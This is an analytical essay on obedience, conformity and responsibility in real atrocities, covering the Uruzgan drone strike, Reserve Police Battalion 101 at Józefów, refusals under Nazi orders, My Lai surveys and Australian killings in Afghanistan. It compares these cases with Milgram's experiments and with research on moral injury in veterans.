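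A twelve-man Special Forces team had flown in before dawn with Afghan troops to search the village of Khod. Its leader, the ground commander, would decide on any air strike, and a controller on his team spoke to the aircrews. A Predator drone filmed the vehicles. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes the drone's pilot and sensor operator sitting side by side at an air base in Nevada, while a mission intelligence coordinator watched the same pictures in another room. Video analysts called screeners watched from Florida and sent the coordinator their findings by text chat. Two Special Forces headquarters also followed the operation, one at Kandahar and a more senior one at Bagram. These people were only part of the workforce, since the Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011).

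The team had some reason for suspicion. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that the Taliban were gathering, and the Afghan soldiers said nobody drove down to Khod at night with headlights on except to bring reinforcements. At 5:34 a.m. the screeners reported a possible weapon, and the pilot passed this on immediately. Over the next four minutes the screeners reported one child, then two. The sensor operator swore and said he doubted it. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not rifles, and told the controller there were two "possible" children. At 5:41 the pilot reported the possible use of human shields without asking the screeners what they had seen.

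The ground commander then asked the headquarters in Kandahar to declare an "AirTIC", which Special Forces used as a precaution to bring aircraft near in case a fight started. A plain "TIC", for "troops in contact", means that a fight has started. By 6:01 the request had reached the helicopter base as a plain TIC, and the crews took off believing that the team was about to be overrun. The staff in Kandahar still regarded it as a precaution, so they began none of the drills for a real fight, which included calling their lawyer.

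While they waited, the drone crew talked about the rules. The pilot wondered how the possible presence of children would affect a strike. He said he was "not worried from our standpoint so much", because the ground commander would have to decide. But the ground commander relied on the pilot for information about who was in the vehicles.

When the vehicles stopped for dawn prayers, they were six or seven kilometres from the nearest troops. At about 6:50 two jets that the ground commander had not wanted flew low overhead, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. By about 7:20 the pilot estimated that they were about 11 kilometres away. The controller had suggested that they might be trying to flank the team. The lead screener, in Florida, thought they were leaving and wrote that they were "too far away from blue forces [coalition troops] to be flanking". The coordinator dismissed this,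 and nobody on the drone crew told the controller about the screener's assessment. The pilot instead reported that the road was turning south, and a few minutes later he told his crew, "I really don't know, man."

The night duty officer at Kandahar, known as the battle captain, was responsible for keeping the operation's log and alerting his superiors. He had been in the post for three weeks and had little training for it. After 5:36 he logged nothing for two hours, and he saw no need to wake anyone. His replacement arrived at 7:35, noticed that the vehicles were moving away from Khod, and went to find the lawyer. Both men thought they had time, and the lawyer reached the operations centre shortly after eight.

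At Bagram, Colonel Gus Benton walked into his operations centre and asked, "Have we dropped?" His deputy argued for waiting until the vehicles were within sight of the team. Benton disagreed, and at 8:20 he telephoned the commander at Kandahar. He gave no direct order, but the commander understood him to want a strike. Soon after, the helicopters fired missiles and rockets into the convoy, as CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* reports.

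### Who could have stopped it?

| Who | What they knew or believed | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | There were children, and the vehicles were leaving | Pressed their doubts on Kandahar, which they could also reach by text chat |
| Drone crew | What the screeners thought, and that the route was unclear | Told the controller |
| Night battle captain | There were reports of children and of weapons | Woken his superiors or called the ground commander |
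| Day battle captain and lawyer | The vehicles were moving away | Asked the ground commander to wait |
| Controller | There might be an armed adolescent in the vehicles | Declined to clear the helicopters |
| Ground commander | Insurgents were coming round to attack him | Waited until his men could see the vehicles |
| Helicopter crews | American troops were in danger (they had no video) | Flown close enough to identify the people |

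The ground commander had the authority to call off the attack but lacked facts that might have led him to do so. The screeners knew some of those facts, but they had no way to speak to him. They had also made a mistake of their own. At about 7:30 they reported 21 men of military age and no women, although there were women in the vehicles. If he had received all their messages exactly as they sent them, he would have had doubts about the convoy's purpose but still would not have known who was in it.

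The drone crew had the best chance of preventing the strike, because they knew of the screeners' doubts and could radio the controller. McHale concluded that they had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). The controller had less chance to stop it. He told McHale that he would have refused to clear a strike on a senior Taliban figure without higher approval, so he knew that he could refuse. But he was thinking about the limits of the ground commander's authority, and a strike on a convoy that seemed to threaten the team fell within them.

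Narrow technical focus explains part of the crew's behaviour. They spent over an hour working out which valley or side road might lead to Khod, and much less time asking whether anyone in the vehicles wanted to go there. Holder (2022) argues in *Compliance Trap* that legal compliance narrowed attention in a similar way, because people who were checking whether a strike would meet the rules stopped looking at the scene in any other way. The hunt for rifles fits this well, since a rifle would make the vehicles a permitted target. But checking the rules can also slow a strike down. The day battle captain accepted that the people in the vehicles were probably hostile, but he was unsure when the rules would let the team call in fire, so he fetched the lawyer. With half an hour more, that question might have delayed the attack.

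The crew, however, were aware of the consequences and looked forward to them. The sensor operator called the convoy a "sweet" target, and the men planned how they would chase survivors. One of the analysts in Florida told McHale that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way". But the pilot said he had made the safest calls for the soldiers on the ground, and that assuming an attack was the cautious choice. He sounds more like one of Haslam and Reicher's engaged followers than like Arendt's Eichmann, because he was protecting his own side and knew what he was helping to do, although he was mistaken about who the targets were.

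That mistake also separates Uruzgan from My Lai. Meadlo could see that the people he was ordered to kill were unarmed. Nobody in the Uruzgan chain received an order to kill people he knew to be civilians, so this was not a crime of obedience in Kelman and Hamilton's sense. It is closer to Kelman's routinization, except that nobody had designed the steps to keep the moral question from arising. "Children" became "possible children" and then "one adolescent", a precaution came to be treated as an emergency, and nobody passed on the screener's doubt outside the chat. Most of the people who did these things had followed their own procedures or made one small judgement.

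The division of labour also made the deaths harder to acknowledge. Drone video showed women and children at the scene, yet the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. The US Air Force (2010) listed failures by ground and air units, the operations centres and its own drone crew. Everyone McHale interviewed had a reason to point to somebody else's part in the deaths, and could do so truthfully. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition forces, formally reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers. He asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew.

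## Do the laboratory findings explain real atrocities?

The people behind the Uruzgan strike thought they were attacking insurgents, but the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 knew their victims were civilians. On 13 July 1942, their commander ordered them to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people in the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it. Milgram's experimenter never made such an offer, so the massacre gives some idea of how many men will kill on orders when the person in charge has told them they may decline.

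### One day at Józefów

The battalion had about 500 men, most of them from Hamburg and too old for front-line service. Their average age was 39, and many had been dock workers or truck drivers. A quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. But they had all grown up before Hitler took power, and most came from a social class whose politics had been anti-Nazi. In *One Day in Jozefow* (1991), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed what they did from West German investigators' interrogations of 210 former members.

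Major Wilhelm Trapp told his officers about the assignment the day before. One lieutenant, who owned a timber business, said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children. He was assigned instead to escort the young men whom the battalion had orders to send to a labour camp.

At daybreak Trapp spoke to the men with tears in his eyes. He said he did not like the orders but they came from above, and it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. He then said any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. After a pause, one man did. His captain began to berate him, and Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others then stepped forward and handed in their rifles.

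Only about one man in forty took up the offer when Trapp made it. Others dropped out once they had seen what the shooting involved. Each policeman in the first squads walked a victim into the forest, made them lie face down, and shot them in the neck at point-blank range. Several men asked their sergeant for a different job and got guard duty on the road, although their captain had refused the same request from others. One man shot an old woman and could not go on. Another stopped when he learned that his second victim was a German, a mother from Kassel there with her daughter. Some lingered by the trucks and tried to look busy, or deliberately fired past their victims. Most of the men assigned to shoot continued until dusk.

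In the last chapter of his 1992 book *Ordinary Men*, which The Montréal Review reprinted in 2024, Browning estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. His estimate is much rougher than Milgram's figure because it depends on what suspects told investigators more than twenty years after the killings.

### How the later killings became easier

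After Józefów, the battalion took part in a few more mass shootings, but it more often cleared ghettos and put people on trains to the Treblinka death camp. Men whom the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps and trained at Trawniki usually did the most brutal work, driving people out of their homes and shooting those who could not walk. The German policemen surrounded the ghetto and guarded the route, and the killing at Treblinka took place out of their sight.

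Decades later the policemen still spoke of Józefów with horror, but they described the later ghetto clearings with detachment and often said, "I was only in the police cordon there." Browning attributes this detachment partly to the division of labour and partly to the experience of Józefów, the first massacre, after which nothing else seemed so terrible. Many men also drank heavily, and one who did not said that such a life was intolerable sober.

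The battalion also patrolled the forests for Jews who had escaped the round-ups, and shot those it found. Officers asked for volunteers for these "Jew hunts" or picked men they knew were willing. The men who had refused at Józefów could mostly avoid taking part, so the killing fell to those who minded it least. Excusing reluctant people in this way also removes those who might have made it harder for the others to carry on.

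Those who refused faced only minor consequences. The first man to step forward at Józefów went on almost every operation against partisans but on no Jew hunts. Another got extra guard duty and no promotion. The lieutenant with the timber business, whom Browning calls Buchmann, told Trapp that he would take part in no further action against Jews without an explicit order. Trapp protected him, and Buchmann received a promotion after his recall to Hamburg. But Buchmann gave way at least once, leading his men to a shooting when Trapp was absent and the local Security Police gave the orders.

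### Conformity or conviction?

Browning thinks the men killed mainly because they did not want to break ranks. The battalion was under orders to shoot the Jews of Józefów whether or not a particular man took part, so anyone who stepped out left an unpleasant job to his comrades. He also risked isolation in a foreign country where he had nobody else to turn to. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, which avoided suggesting that they were morally better than the men who shot. One man who took part in the shooting told investigators that he had not wanted his comrades to think he was a coward.

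Browning also gives some weight to careers and deference. Two men who refused mentioned that they had civilian livelihoods to return to and did not need promotion in the police. He thinks antisemitic propaganda contributed by placing Jews outside the community toward which the men felt any obligation, but he doubts that it turned them into killers. Only two articles in about two hundred issues of the police's ideological newsletter dealt entirely with Jews. The most thorough pamphlet on race appeared in 1943, too late to have prepared the men for Józefów.

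The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen drew a very different conclusion from the same court records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism, and that the men killed because they believed the Jews deserved to die. On this view, the thin newsletters prove little, since nobody needed to teach the men what they already believed. His explanation resembles Fiske and Rai's claim that violent people mostly think they are doing right.

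Browning and Goldhagen disagree most sharply about how much to believe the policemen's own accounts of reluctance. Goldhagen discounted statements in which a man excused himself unless other evidence confirmed them. He attributed the vomiting and the requests for relief to disgust at blood and splintered bone, which a man can feel while approving of the killing. Browning thinks many of the men were truly distressed about what they were doing, and he objects that Goldhagen, by following this rule, discards most of the evidence against his own theory without weighing it.

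Trapp's offer is consistent with both explanations. Goldhagen can say that men who could have refused but did not must have been willing, and Browning can say that they were willing only in the sense that shooting seemed easier than stepping out in front of everyone.

Almost none of the policemen mentioned antisemitism, and the interrogators hardly asked about it. Browning leaves open whether the men were silent because antisemitism did not matter or because it mattered too much to discuss. They also had a legal reason to keep quiet, because West German law treated a killing from racial hatred as murder. This weakens one of Browning's arguments. He borrows Milgram's observation that people would rather say they obeyed than admit they conformed, since only obedience seems to excuse them, and he infers that conformity must have mattered even more than the policemen conceded. That is a good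 reason to rank conformity above obedience, but not above hatred, because hatred was the most dangerous motive to admit.

Goldhagen's explanation, which is based on German culture, cannot cover the men from Trawniki, who were mostly Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians, although they may have had an antisemitism of their own. The policeman who stopped at the woman from Kassel is hard for both historians to explain. If he had simply wanted Jews dead, her birthplace should not have mattered, but he had evidently been able to shoot a Polish Jew a few minutes earlier. Buchmann said that he had known many Jews through his business, and according to Browning he was the only one to bring this up.

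Most historians have rejected Goldhagen's single-cause explanation, though many give ideology more weight than Browning did in 1992. Frydel's *Ordinary Men?* credits Browning with setting the terms of the later debate about the police battalions. According to The New York Review of Books, research since 2000 has largely confirmed and extended the earlier findings, and no serious scholar now denies that ordinary German men became mass killers. That leaves much room for disagreement about why they did.

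### Did refusing mean death?

German defendants usually told postwar courts that they had no choice, because a man who refused to shoot would have been shot or sent to a concentration camp. David Kitterman (1988), in *Those Who Said "No!"*, checked this claim against the files of West German war-crimes investigators. He found 85 cases in which one or more people refused to help kill civilians or Soviet prisoners of war, and no proof in any of them that someone had died for refusing.

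| What happened to those who refused | Cases (of 85) |
|---|---|
| Nothing bad | 49 |
| Reprimands, or threats that nobody carried out | 15 |
| Transfer to another unit or back to Germany | 14 |
| Demotion or no further promotion | 7 |
| House arrest or an investigation, later dropped | 5 |
| Other duties at the killing, such as digging the pit | 4 |
| Punitive transfer to a combat unit | 3 |
| Resignation or removal from the post | 3 |
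| Break-up of the unit after its officer refused | 2 |
| Concentration camp | 1 |

The rows add up to more than 85 because some cases had several consequences. One of the men transferred to combat as a punishment later died in action.

Nikolaus Hornig, a police lieutenant, was ordered in November 1941 to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners. He refused as a lawyer, a Catholic and an officer, and explained to his men that the order was a crime. None of them shot, though they sealed off the site. The SS and police court twice convicted him of undermining the troops' fighting spirit, and he was held in Buchenwald until the end of the war, though he kept his rank and pay. Kitterman maintains that Hornig's offence was teaching his men about the law, and that the refusal itself was secondary. The distinction is legally sound, but it probably would not have reassured another officer who was thinking of speaking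 up.

Other evidence agrees with Kitterman's. In 1967 Herbert Jäger studied 103 cases, many of which Kitterman also examined. Witnesses originally claimed that the man who refused had suffered serious harm in fourteen of them, but in some the harm had not happened, and in others it had happened for a different reason. Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews* reports that Kitterman later raised his total to 135 cases, still without a death. Browning adds that in hundreds of trials no defence lawyer managed to document an execution for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

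The files have gaps. A private whose officer shot him on the spot might have left no trace. In one case, a drunken officer drew his pistol on two men who refused to shoot twenty women and children they had met on a road, and the men had to raise their loaded rifles in self-defence. Also, 57 of Kitterman's 85 cases involved officers, who knew the regulations and had superiors they could appeal to. But defence lawyers had strong reason to look for a man who had died for refusing, and their failure to find one is strong evidence that such punishment was at least very rare.

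The men may not have known this at the time. A soldier who sincerely but wrongly expects to be shot is still afraid, and officers in many units probably encouraged the belief. In Battalion 101, though, few could have believed it after Trapp silenced the captain in front of them all.

More than half of the people in Kitterman's cases refused by simply saying no. Others asked for a transfer, pleaded ill health, or said that executions were not their unit's job. When the SS security service asked Major Bernhard Griese for men to help shoot Jews, he travelled to Königsberg and obtained a written order not to supply any unless his own commander told him to in writing. His battalion took no part, but the security service shot the 365 victims itself while he was away. A man could refuse safely and still save nobody, and some of his comrades would have taken that as a reason not to refuse.

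Officers given the same order could react differently. In October 1941, a German army battalion commander told his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. According to *Ordinary Soldiers*, a teaching text from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, one complied at once and another reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his first sergeant to do the shooting and withdrew to his office.

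### What Americans said they would do at My Lai

In 1971, after Calley's conviction, Herbert Kelman and Lee Lawrence asked a national sample of Americans what they would do if ordered to shoot the inhabitants of a Vietnamese village, including old men, women and children. Half said they would obey, according to *Crimes of Obedience*, Isenman's (1990) review of the book that Kelman and Hamilton later wrote about the survey. TIME's *Malaise and My Lai* reports that two-thirds of the 989 respondents thought most people would shoot, and that opponents of putting Calley on trial outnumbered supporters by more than five to three.

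Milgram's Yale students had predicted that hardly anyone would go to 450 volts, yet many Americans said that they would shoot villagers. One reason may be that people regard obedience as a soldier's duty, whereas nobody has a duty to obey a psychologist. Another is that in the spring of 1971, saying "I would refuse" in effect meant condemning Calley. Sympathy for him was widespread. In a Harris poll of 1,600 adults that April, reproduced by Digital History, 65% disagreed with the verdict. In a poll collected by Famous Trials, 77% agreed that the soldiers at My Lai were only following orders.

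Kelman and Hamilton divided survey respondents by how they thought about responsibility. One group held soldiers responsible for what they did under orders and favoured prosecuting the soldiers involved in the My Lai massacre. The other group blamed the highest superiors instead of the soldiers. The researchers had already concluded from Milgram's experiments that a person's idea of responsibility determines whether he will defy an immoral order. The survey can't confirm this, because it recorded only what people said and didn't test how they respond to orders. The grouping is also partly circular, because the researchers assigned respondents to groups partly by their views on the prosecution.

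Kelman and Hamilton went on to describe different ways of relating to authority:

- *Rule-oriented* people obey to stay out of trouble.
- *Role-oriented* people obey because they see it as their duty.
- *Value-oriented* people judge an order by their own principles and are readier to refuse.

The researchers treated these as ideal types that everyone combines in different proportions. The officers who refused in Kitterman's files fit the scheme only loosely. Some cited conscience, as a value-oriented person would, but others appealed to their role, saying that police officers or front-line soldiers were not hangmen. A strong sense of duty can stop a man from killing prisoners if he thinks that is not part of his duty.

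Opinion had shifted by 1976, when the researchers repeated the survey and a majority approved of Calley's trial and said they would refuse to shoot. People's capacity to resist an order is unlikely to have changed so much in five years, so the answers probably reflect respondents' views of the war and of Calley more than what they would have done in the village.

A later survey of 750 Americans by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that people more readily excuse soldiers whose side did not start the war. Respondents gave "moral license to anybody that they think is fighting on a just side", Sagan says in Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers*, although he had expected them to favour American troops. Soldiers who believe in their cause therefore have some reason to expect the public to forgive them.

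### Killing prisoners in Afghanistan

In 2020 an official inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton reported evidence that elite Australian troops had unlawfully killed 39 Afghan prisoners, farmers and other noncombatants. The inquiry placed most of the responsibility on patrol commanders, the corporals and sergeants who led small teams, and found no evidence that senior commanders had ordered the killings or known about them. It reported credible information that some patrol commanders told new soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice called *blooding*, and that soldiers then planted weapons or radios on the dead.

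The junior soldiers' position resembled Meadlo's more than that of the men at Józefów. A patrol commander whom a soldier admired, and who could advance or end his career, stood beside him and told him to shoot an unarmed person. The killing was also an initiation, so a soldier who refused the order was also turning down membership of the group. Browning's account of comradeship therefore applies here too, although these soldiers were elite volunteers rather than middle-aged conscripts.

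As far as the inquiry could tell, the patrol commanders were not obeying anyone. Kelman and Hamilton's phrase "crime of obedience" therefore applies to the soldier who shot on instructions, but probably not to the commander who gave them, unless his superiors had somehow signalled approval. Culture can explain why such an instruction seemed normal in a patrol, but it doesn't show that the official chain of command wanted the killings.

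The prosecutions have been slow. In 2023, Oliver Schulz became the first veteran of the Afghan campaign to face a war-crime charge. The second is Ben Roberts-Smith, a former Special Air Service (SAS) corporal who holds the Victoria Cross, the highest award for bravery, and whom police arrested in April 2026. He faces two counts of war-crime murder and three of aiding or abetting it, over five deaths in 2009 and 2012, according to AP's *Decorated Australian veteran remains behind bars on Afghan war crime charges* (2026). Police allege that he either shot the victims or ordered a subordinate to do so. Prosecutors describe one of the alleged orders as blooding, according to Meta.mk's *Пет обвиненија за убиство, австралискиот војник Бен Робертс-Смит се суди*, which relays a BBC report.

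Roberts-Smith denies all the allegations, and no criminal court has yet decided whether the charges are true. In 2023, a judge in a defamation case he had brought found substantial truth in newspaper allegations that he had killed unarmed Afghans, but civil courts require less proof than criminal ones, as Report's *Top Australian soldier charged with war crimes to remain in jail* (2026) notes. In a radio interview broadcast on 22 October 2026, he said that he "didn't bloody murder anyone", according to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026).

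### Where the laboratory fits, and where it does not

Several of Milgram's results have parallels at Józefów. More men stopped once they were face to face with a victim, just as fewer participants obeyed when they could see or touch the learner. The policemen felt little responsibility when others did the killing out of sight, like the participants who only read out the questions. When the experimenter was away, some of Milgram's participants secretly gave weaker shocks than ordered. Policemen similarly claimed to have spared infants and people in hiding when nobody was watching, on patrol or in the confusion of a ghetto clearing, though they had an obvious reason to say so.

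The laboratory findings on authority fit the battalion less well. Trapp was a very weak authority who wept, said he disliked the orders and stayed away from the forest. In the laboratory, obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left or when participants could choose the shock level. If authority had worked the same way in the battalion, most of the men should have put down their rifles. Browning points out that Trapp also invoked a more distant authority that was strong, and that his men were fond of him and may not have wanted to let him down. Browning concedes that the battalion and the experiments differ too much for a scientific comparison.

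Most of Milgram's participants stopped when two fellow teachers refused, but at Józefów hardly anyone followed the dozen men who refused in front of everybody. This is probably because the two rebels in the laboratory were two-thirds of the group, while the dozen at Józefów were a tiny minority, and anyone who joined them would have been leaving hundreds of comrades behind. In another experiment, Milgram had two confederates propose stronger and stronger shocks, and the real participants raised the shocks about half as far as the confederates proposed. Peers can therefore increase cruelty as well as prevent it. Soldiers also normally live with their peers, whereas Milgram's participants met theirs that day and could expect never to see them again.

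Browning also saw a similarity between the battalion and the guards in Philip Zimbardo's 1971 Stanford prison experiment. About a third of the guards were cruel, a middle group followed the rules, and two were kind to the prisoners. The resemblance is striking, but it is weak evidence because there were only eleven guards and later research showed that the experimenters had coached them to be tough.

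Fear of punishment was absent from the laboratory and, for the most part, from Battalion 101. In this respect, the experiments resemble the battalion's case more than they resemble German defendants' claims in court that they had feared punishment. But Erdemović pleaded duress for his actions at Srebrenica, and experiments that participants are free to leave can't measure how much a real threat adds to obedience.

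Milgram's participants also had no reason for revenge, because the learner was a pleasant stranger who had done them no harm. Browning distinguishes atrocities of battlefield frenzy, committed by men bitter about their losses, from atrocities that carry out a policy. He puts My Lai in the first group. The policemen's killings at Józefów belong in the second, since most of the men had never been in combat or lost a comrade. Milgram's calm procedure is closer to the second kind, so his findings may explain Józefów better than My Lai.

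Haslam and Reicher's theory of engaged followership holds that participants continued mainly because they shared a belief in science, which was a kind of ideology. But they had not been told for a decade that the learner belonged to a race of parasites, as Germans had been told about Jews. Milgram acknowledged this difference, and his experiments can't show how much such propaganda contributed to the killing, which is what Browning and Goldhagen dispute.

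Milgram's sessions also lasted only about an hour, while the battalion went on killing for more than a year. Many of the men who had been horrified in the forest later volunteered for firing squads and "Jew hunts". Browning concludes that brutality was more an effect of the killing than its cause. The rising voltages in Milgram's experiment show how one step can lead to the next within a session, but he could not observe how months of such acts change people.

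The laboratory findings have the most difficulty explaining initiative. Milgram's participants waited for instructions, and almost none gave the maximum shock when they could choose the level. In the battalion, Lieutenant Gnade at first hurried his men away from Minsk to avoid taking part in killing, but later came to enjoy it. If the inquiry was right, the Australian patrol commanders invented a ritual of killing that their superiors had not asked for. Milgram's findings may help to explain why a frightened new soldier shoots when his patrol commander tells him to, but they offer very little on why the commander gave the order.

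## Why do some people judge afterwards that they did wrong?

A new soldier who shoots a prisoner on his patrol commander's orders may hardly hesitate, yet still condemn himself for it ten years later. Clinicians who treat veterans use the term *moral injury* for the lasting guilt, shame or sense of betrayal that can follow such an act. Their research shows that killing in war troubles many people afterwards, but it provides much less evidence about whether an order makes the guilt lighter or heavier.

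### Betrayal and transgression

The American psychiatrist Jonathan Shay used the phrase "moral injury" in *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994). He had treated Vietnam veterans whose guilt, shame and anger did not fit the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In his account, moral injury occurs when a leader with legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation, and the soldier is one of the people the leader wrongs.

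In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues described a second form, in which a person does, fails to prevent, sees or learns of something that violates his own deeply held moral beliefs. *Moral Injury in Elite Sport*, an article that extends the idea to athletes, presents both accounts. A wrongful order can produce both forms at once. Meadlo could blame himself for shooting the villagers at My Lai and also resent the officer who had told him to.

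PTSD is mainly a disorder of fear. It follows exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence, and its symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. Moral injury can occur without any danger to oneself. The two often occur together, but *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, cites evidence that guilt and self-blame are more closely tied to harm people have done than to threats to their own lives.

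Moral injury is not a psychiatric diagnosis, and researchers still define it in different ways. One common measure, the Moral Injury Events Scale, has nine items about transgressions and betrayals. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues note in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (2026) that some research teams have found two underlying factors in the answers and others have found three.

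The scale also relies on each person's own judgment of what counts as a violation. If two men shoot the same prisoner and only one thinks it was wrong, only he will report a transgression of his own. This makes the scale useful for finding people who need help, but it can't show how people who have done wrong usually feel.

### Killing and later symptoms

Many soldiers in ground combat kill someone. According to *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat*, between 40% and 65% of American soldiers and marines who fought in Iraq reported killing an enemy. About 15% of the soldiers and 30% of the marines reported killing a noncombatant.

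The psychologist Shira Maguen and her colleagues have done much of the research on the effects of killing in war. They first used a 1980s government survey of Vietnam veterans. Among 259 men who had also had a clinical interview, those who had killed had more PTSD symptoms, more trouble functioning and more violent behaviour, even after the researchers allowed for how much combat each man had seen. Maguen told her university, UCSF (2009), that the team was surprised by how far "the effects of being in combat faded in comparison".

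The same pattern appeared in a much larger group of soldiers. *The impact of reported direct and indirect killing on mental health symptoms* (2010) covers 2,797 Americans returning from Iraq, 40% of whom said they had killed or been responsible for killing. Killing predicted PTSD symptoms, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems after the researchers controlled for combat exposure. Maguen, Metzler and colleagues (2012) returned to the Vietnam survey and concluded, in *Killing in Combat May Be Independently Associated With Suicidal Ideation*, that the link between killing and suicidal thoughts may remain after accounting for PTSD, depression and substance use.

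Taking part in an atrocity seems to carry its own psychological risk. Clinical Edge's *US Veterans Have Heightened Psychological Risk* (2016) summarises a study of 603 male Vietnam veterans who had sought help. The researchers separated the direct effects of taking part from the effects that came through guilt and PTSD, and suggested that the damage may extend well beyond guilt and PTSD.

These findings don't prove that killing causes the symptoms. The men who killed had probably been in the worst of the fighting, and a questionnaire about combat exposure can only partly correct for that. A man who is already depressed may also dwell on a killing that he would otherwise have stopped thinking about. Still, the link has appeared in veterans of two very different wars, and it remained after controlling for combat exposure.

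### Does an order protect a person from guilt?

Milgram and Bandura would both expect an order to give some protection, since a person who holds his superior responsible has less reason to blame himself. Shay's account suggests that the order may itself cause further injury. Research on veterans can't settle this, because researchers have sorted killings by victim (combatant, civilian or prisoner) but don't seem to have directly compared killing under orders with killing by choice. That comparison would be hard to make because most killing in combat lies somewhere between the two. A soldier under a general order to attack still decides when and at whom to fire.

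The closest evidence is about feelings of responsibility in the US Air Force's drone units. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) reports a survey of 715 people in these units who had watched at least one traumatic event. The more often they had felt partly responsible for the injury or death of bystanders, the more likely they were to meet the symptom criteria for PTSD. Colon Rivera's team studied about 370 drone personnel and found that, of 16 kinds of event, the ones involving noncombatants or a sense of responsibility had the strongest links with moral injury.

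These results suggest that if an order reduces a person's sense of responsibility, it might spare them some distress. But distress can also make people blame themselves more.

British crews of the Reaper, an armed drone, work under almost the opposite arrangement, in which the pilot makes the final decision to fire and may refuse. Peter Lee, an ethicist and former Royal Air Force chaplain, interviewed 66 current and former crew members for a book. He told Brookman-Byrne (2020), in *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies*, that none of them regretted any particular strike, and suggested that the right to refuse may be part of the reason. Someone who could have refused has presumably decided that the strike was right. The right to refuse also prevents some strikes that crews would have regretted, so it may reduce guilt without changing how anyone thinks about responsibility.

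The protection an order gives probably depends on what the superior does later. If the superior denies giving it, as Medina did, the soldier loses his excuse and may also feel betrayed. Colon Rivera and colleagues found that support from leaders was related mainly to the betrayal part of moral injury, which fits this idea, though they did not ask about orders.

Some veterans refuse to excuse themselves even when a therapist offers something close to an excuse. Burkman, Gloria and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment for Moral Injury*, describe a therapy for people distressed by having killed. The therapist explains how training and unit dynamics make killing possible, and questions exaggerated beliefs such as "I deserve to suffer for killing." But the therapy also accepts that some guilt is accurate. Many patients at first reject self-forgiveness because they think it would mean avoiding responsibility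 for what they did.

In a pilot trial with 33 veterans, those who had the therapy improved more than those on a waiting list in PTSD symptoms (*p* = 0.033) and in distress over the belief that they deserved to suffer (*p* = 0.009). A waiting list is a weak comparison, because any regular conversation with a sympathetic therapist might have helped.

### What changes between the act and the judgement

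In November 1969, soon after the press broke the story of My Lai, Meadlo told Mike Wallace in a CBS television interview that he had shot the villagers because he felt he was under orders. He said he had thought he was doing the right thing because he had lost friends in the company. He felt good immediately afterwards, he said, but the killings began to trouble him later that day.

An American drone crewman gave a similar account to Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer who interviewed more than a hundred people who had killed from a drone. *Distance in War* (Campo, 2015) quotes the crewman anonymously. After his first strike, the crew zoomed in on the body to assess the damage. He went home that night and could not talk to his wife. About four days later he started thinking about a child growing up without the father he had killed. After two weeks he broke down and sought help, because he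 "wanted to know if God was OK with what i was doing".

Neither man describes learning a new fact about his victims. The crewman still believed that the dead man had been trying to kill Americans, but now he also thought of him as a father, which he could in principle have done before the strike.

In other cases, new facts change the judgement. The men who attacked the convoy in Uruzgan believed they were striking insurgents until the video showed women and children. Lee describes a British crew member he calls Jamie, who took part in unintentionally killing four civilians in Afghanistan in 2011. Jamie still works on the Reaper, but killing has never become normal for him. Someone can feel this kind of guilt without having been morally blind earlier, because Jamie would have had the same standards before the strike and applied them to different facts.

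People may also judge their actions differently after they leave the group in which killing was ordinary. One of Lee's interviewees, Nige, said that killing became "very, very normal" over time, and that on the Reaper force "what is 'normal' is not normal. But you think it is." He thought critically about this only afterwards. In Campo's study, aircrew from squadrons that did not usually socialise after a mission were over three times as likely to report a negative emotional response to their first strike. Comrades may comfort one another or give one another reasons why the killing was right, and either would make a negative response less likely.

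Contact with victims can also come after the killing. A soldier in a firefight may never see the family of the man he shot, but a drone often stays overhead after a strike, so its crew may see them. One British pilot quoted in Lee's *Drone crews and moral engagement* (2017) had watched a wife and children receive the body. Burkman's therapy tries to create such contact years later by having veterans write to the person they killed and ask for forgiveness. Burkman and colleagues contrast the humanity these letters bring out with the dehumanisation that often makes killing easier.

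Public condemnation may add to guilt, but it is hard to tell how much it added to Meadlo's. He spoke as the country was learning about My Lai, though by his own account he had been troubled since the day of the killings. Most Americans later told pollsters that they disagreed with Calley's conviction, so a soldier from C Company could have found many people willing to excuse him.

### How far can we trust what people remember?

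Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. A man who learns that a convoy contained children may remember a bad feeling he did not have at the time.

The motives people remember can change with the setting. In the television interview, Meadlo talked about orders and dead friends. At Calley's trial, he testified that he had expected the villagers to attack at any moment, and he maintained this even when the prosecutor asked about babies in their mothers' arms. He might have felt grief, fear and a duty to obey at the same time. But fear was the most useful motive to report in court, because it made the shooting sound like a response to danger.

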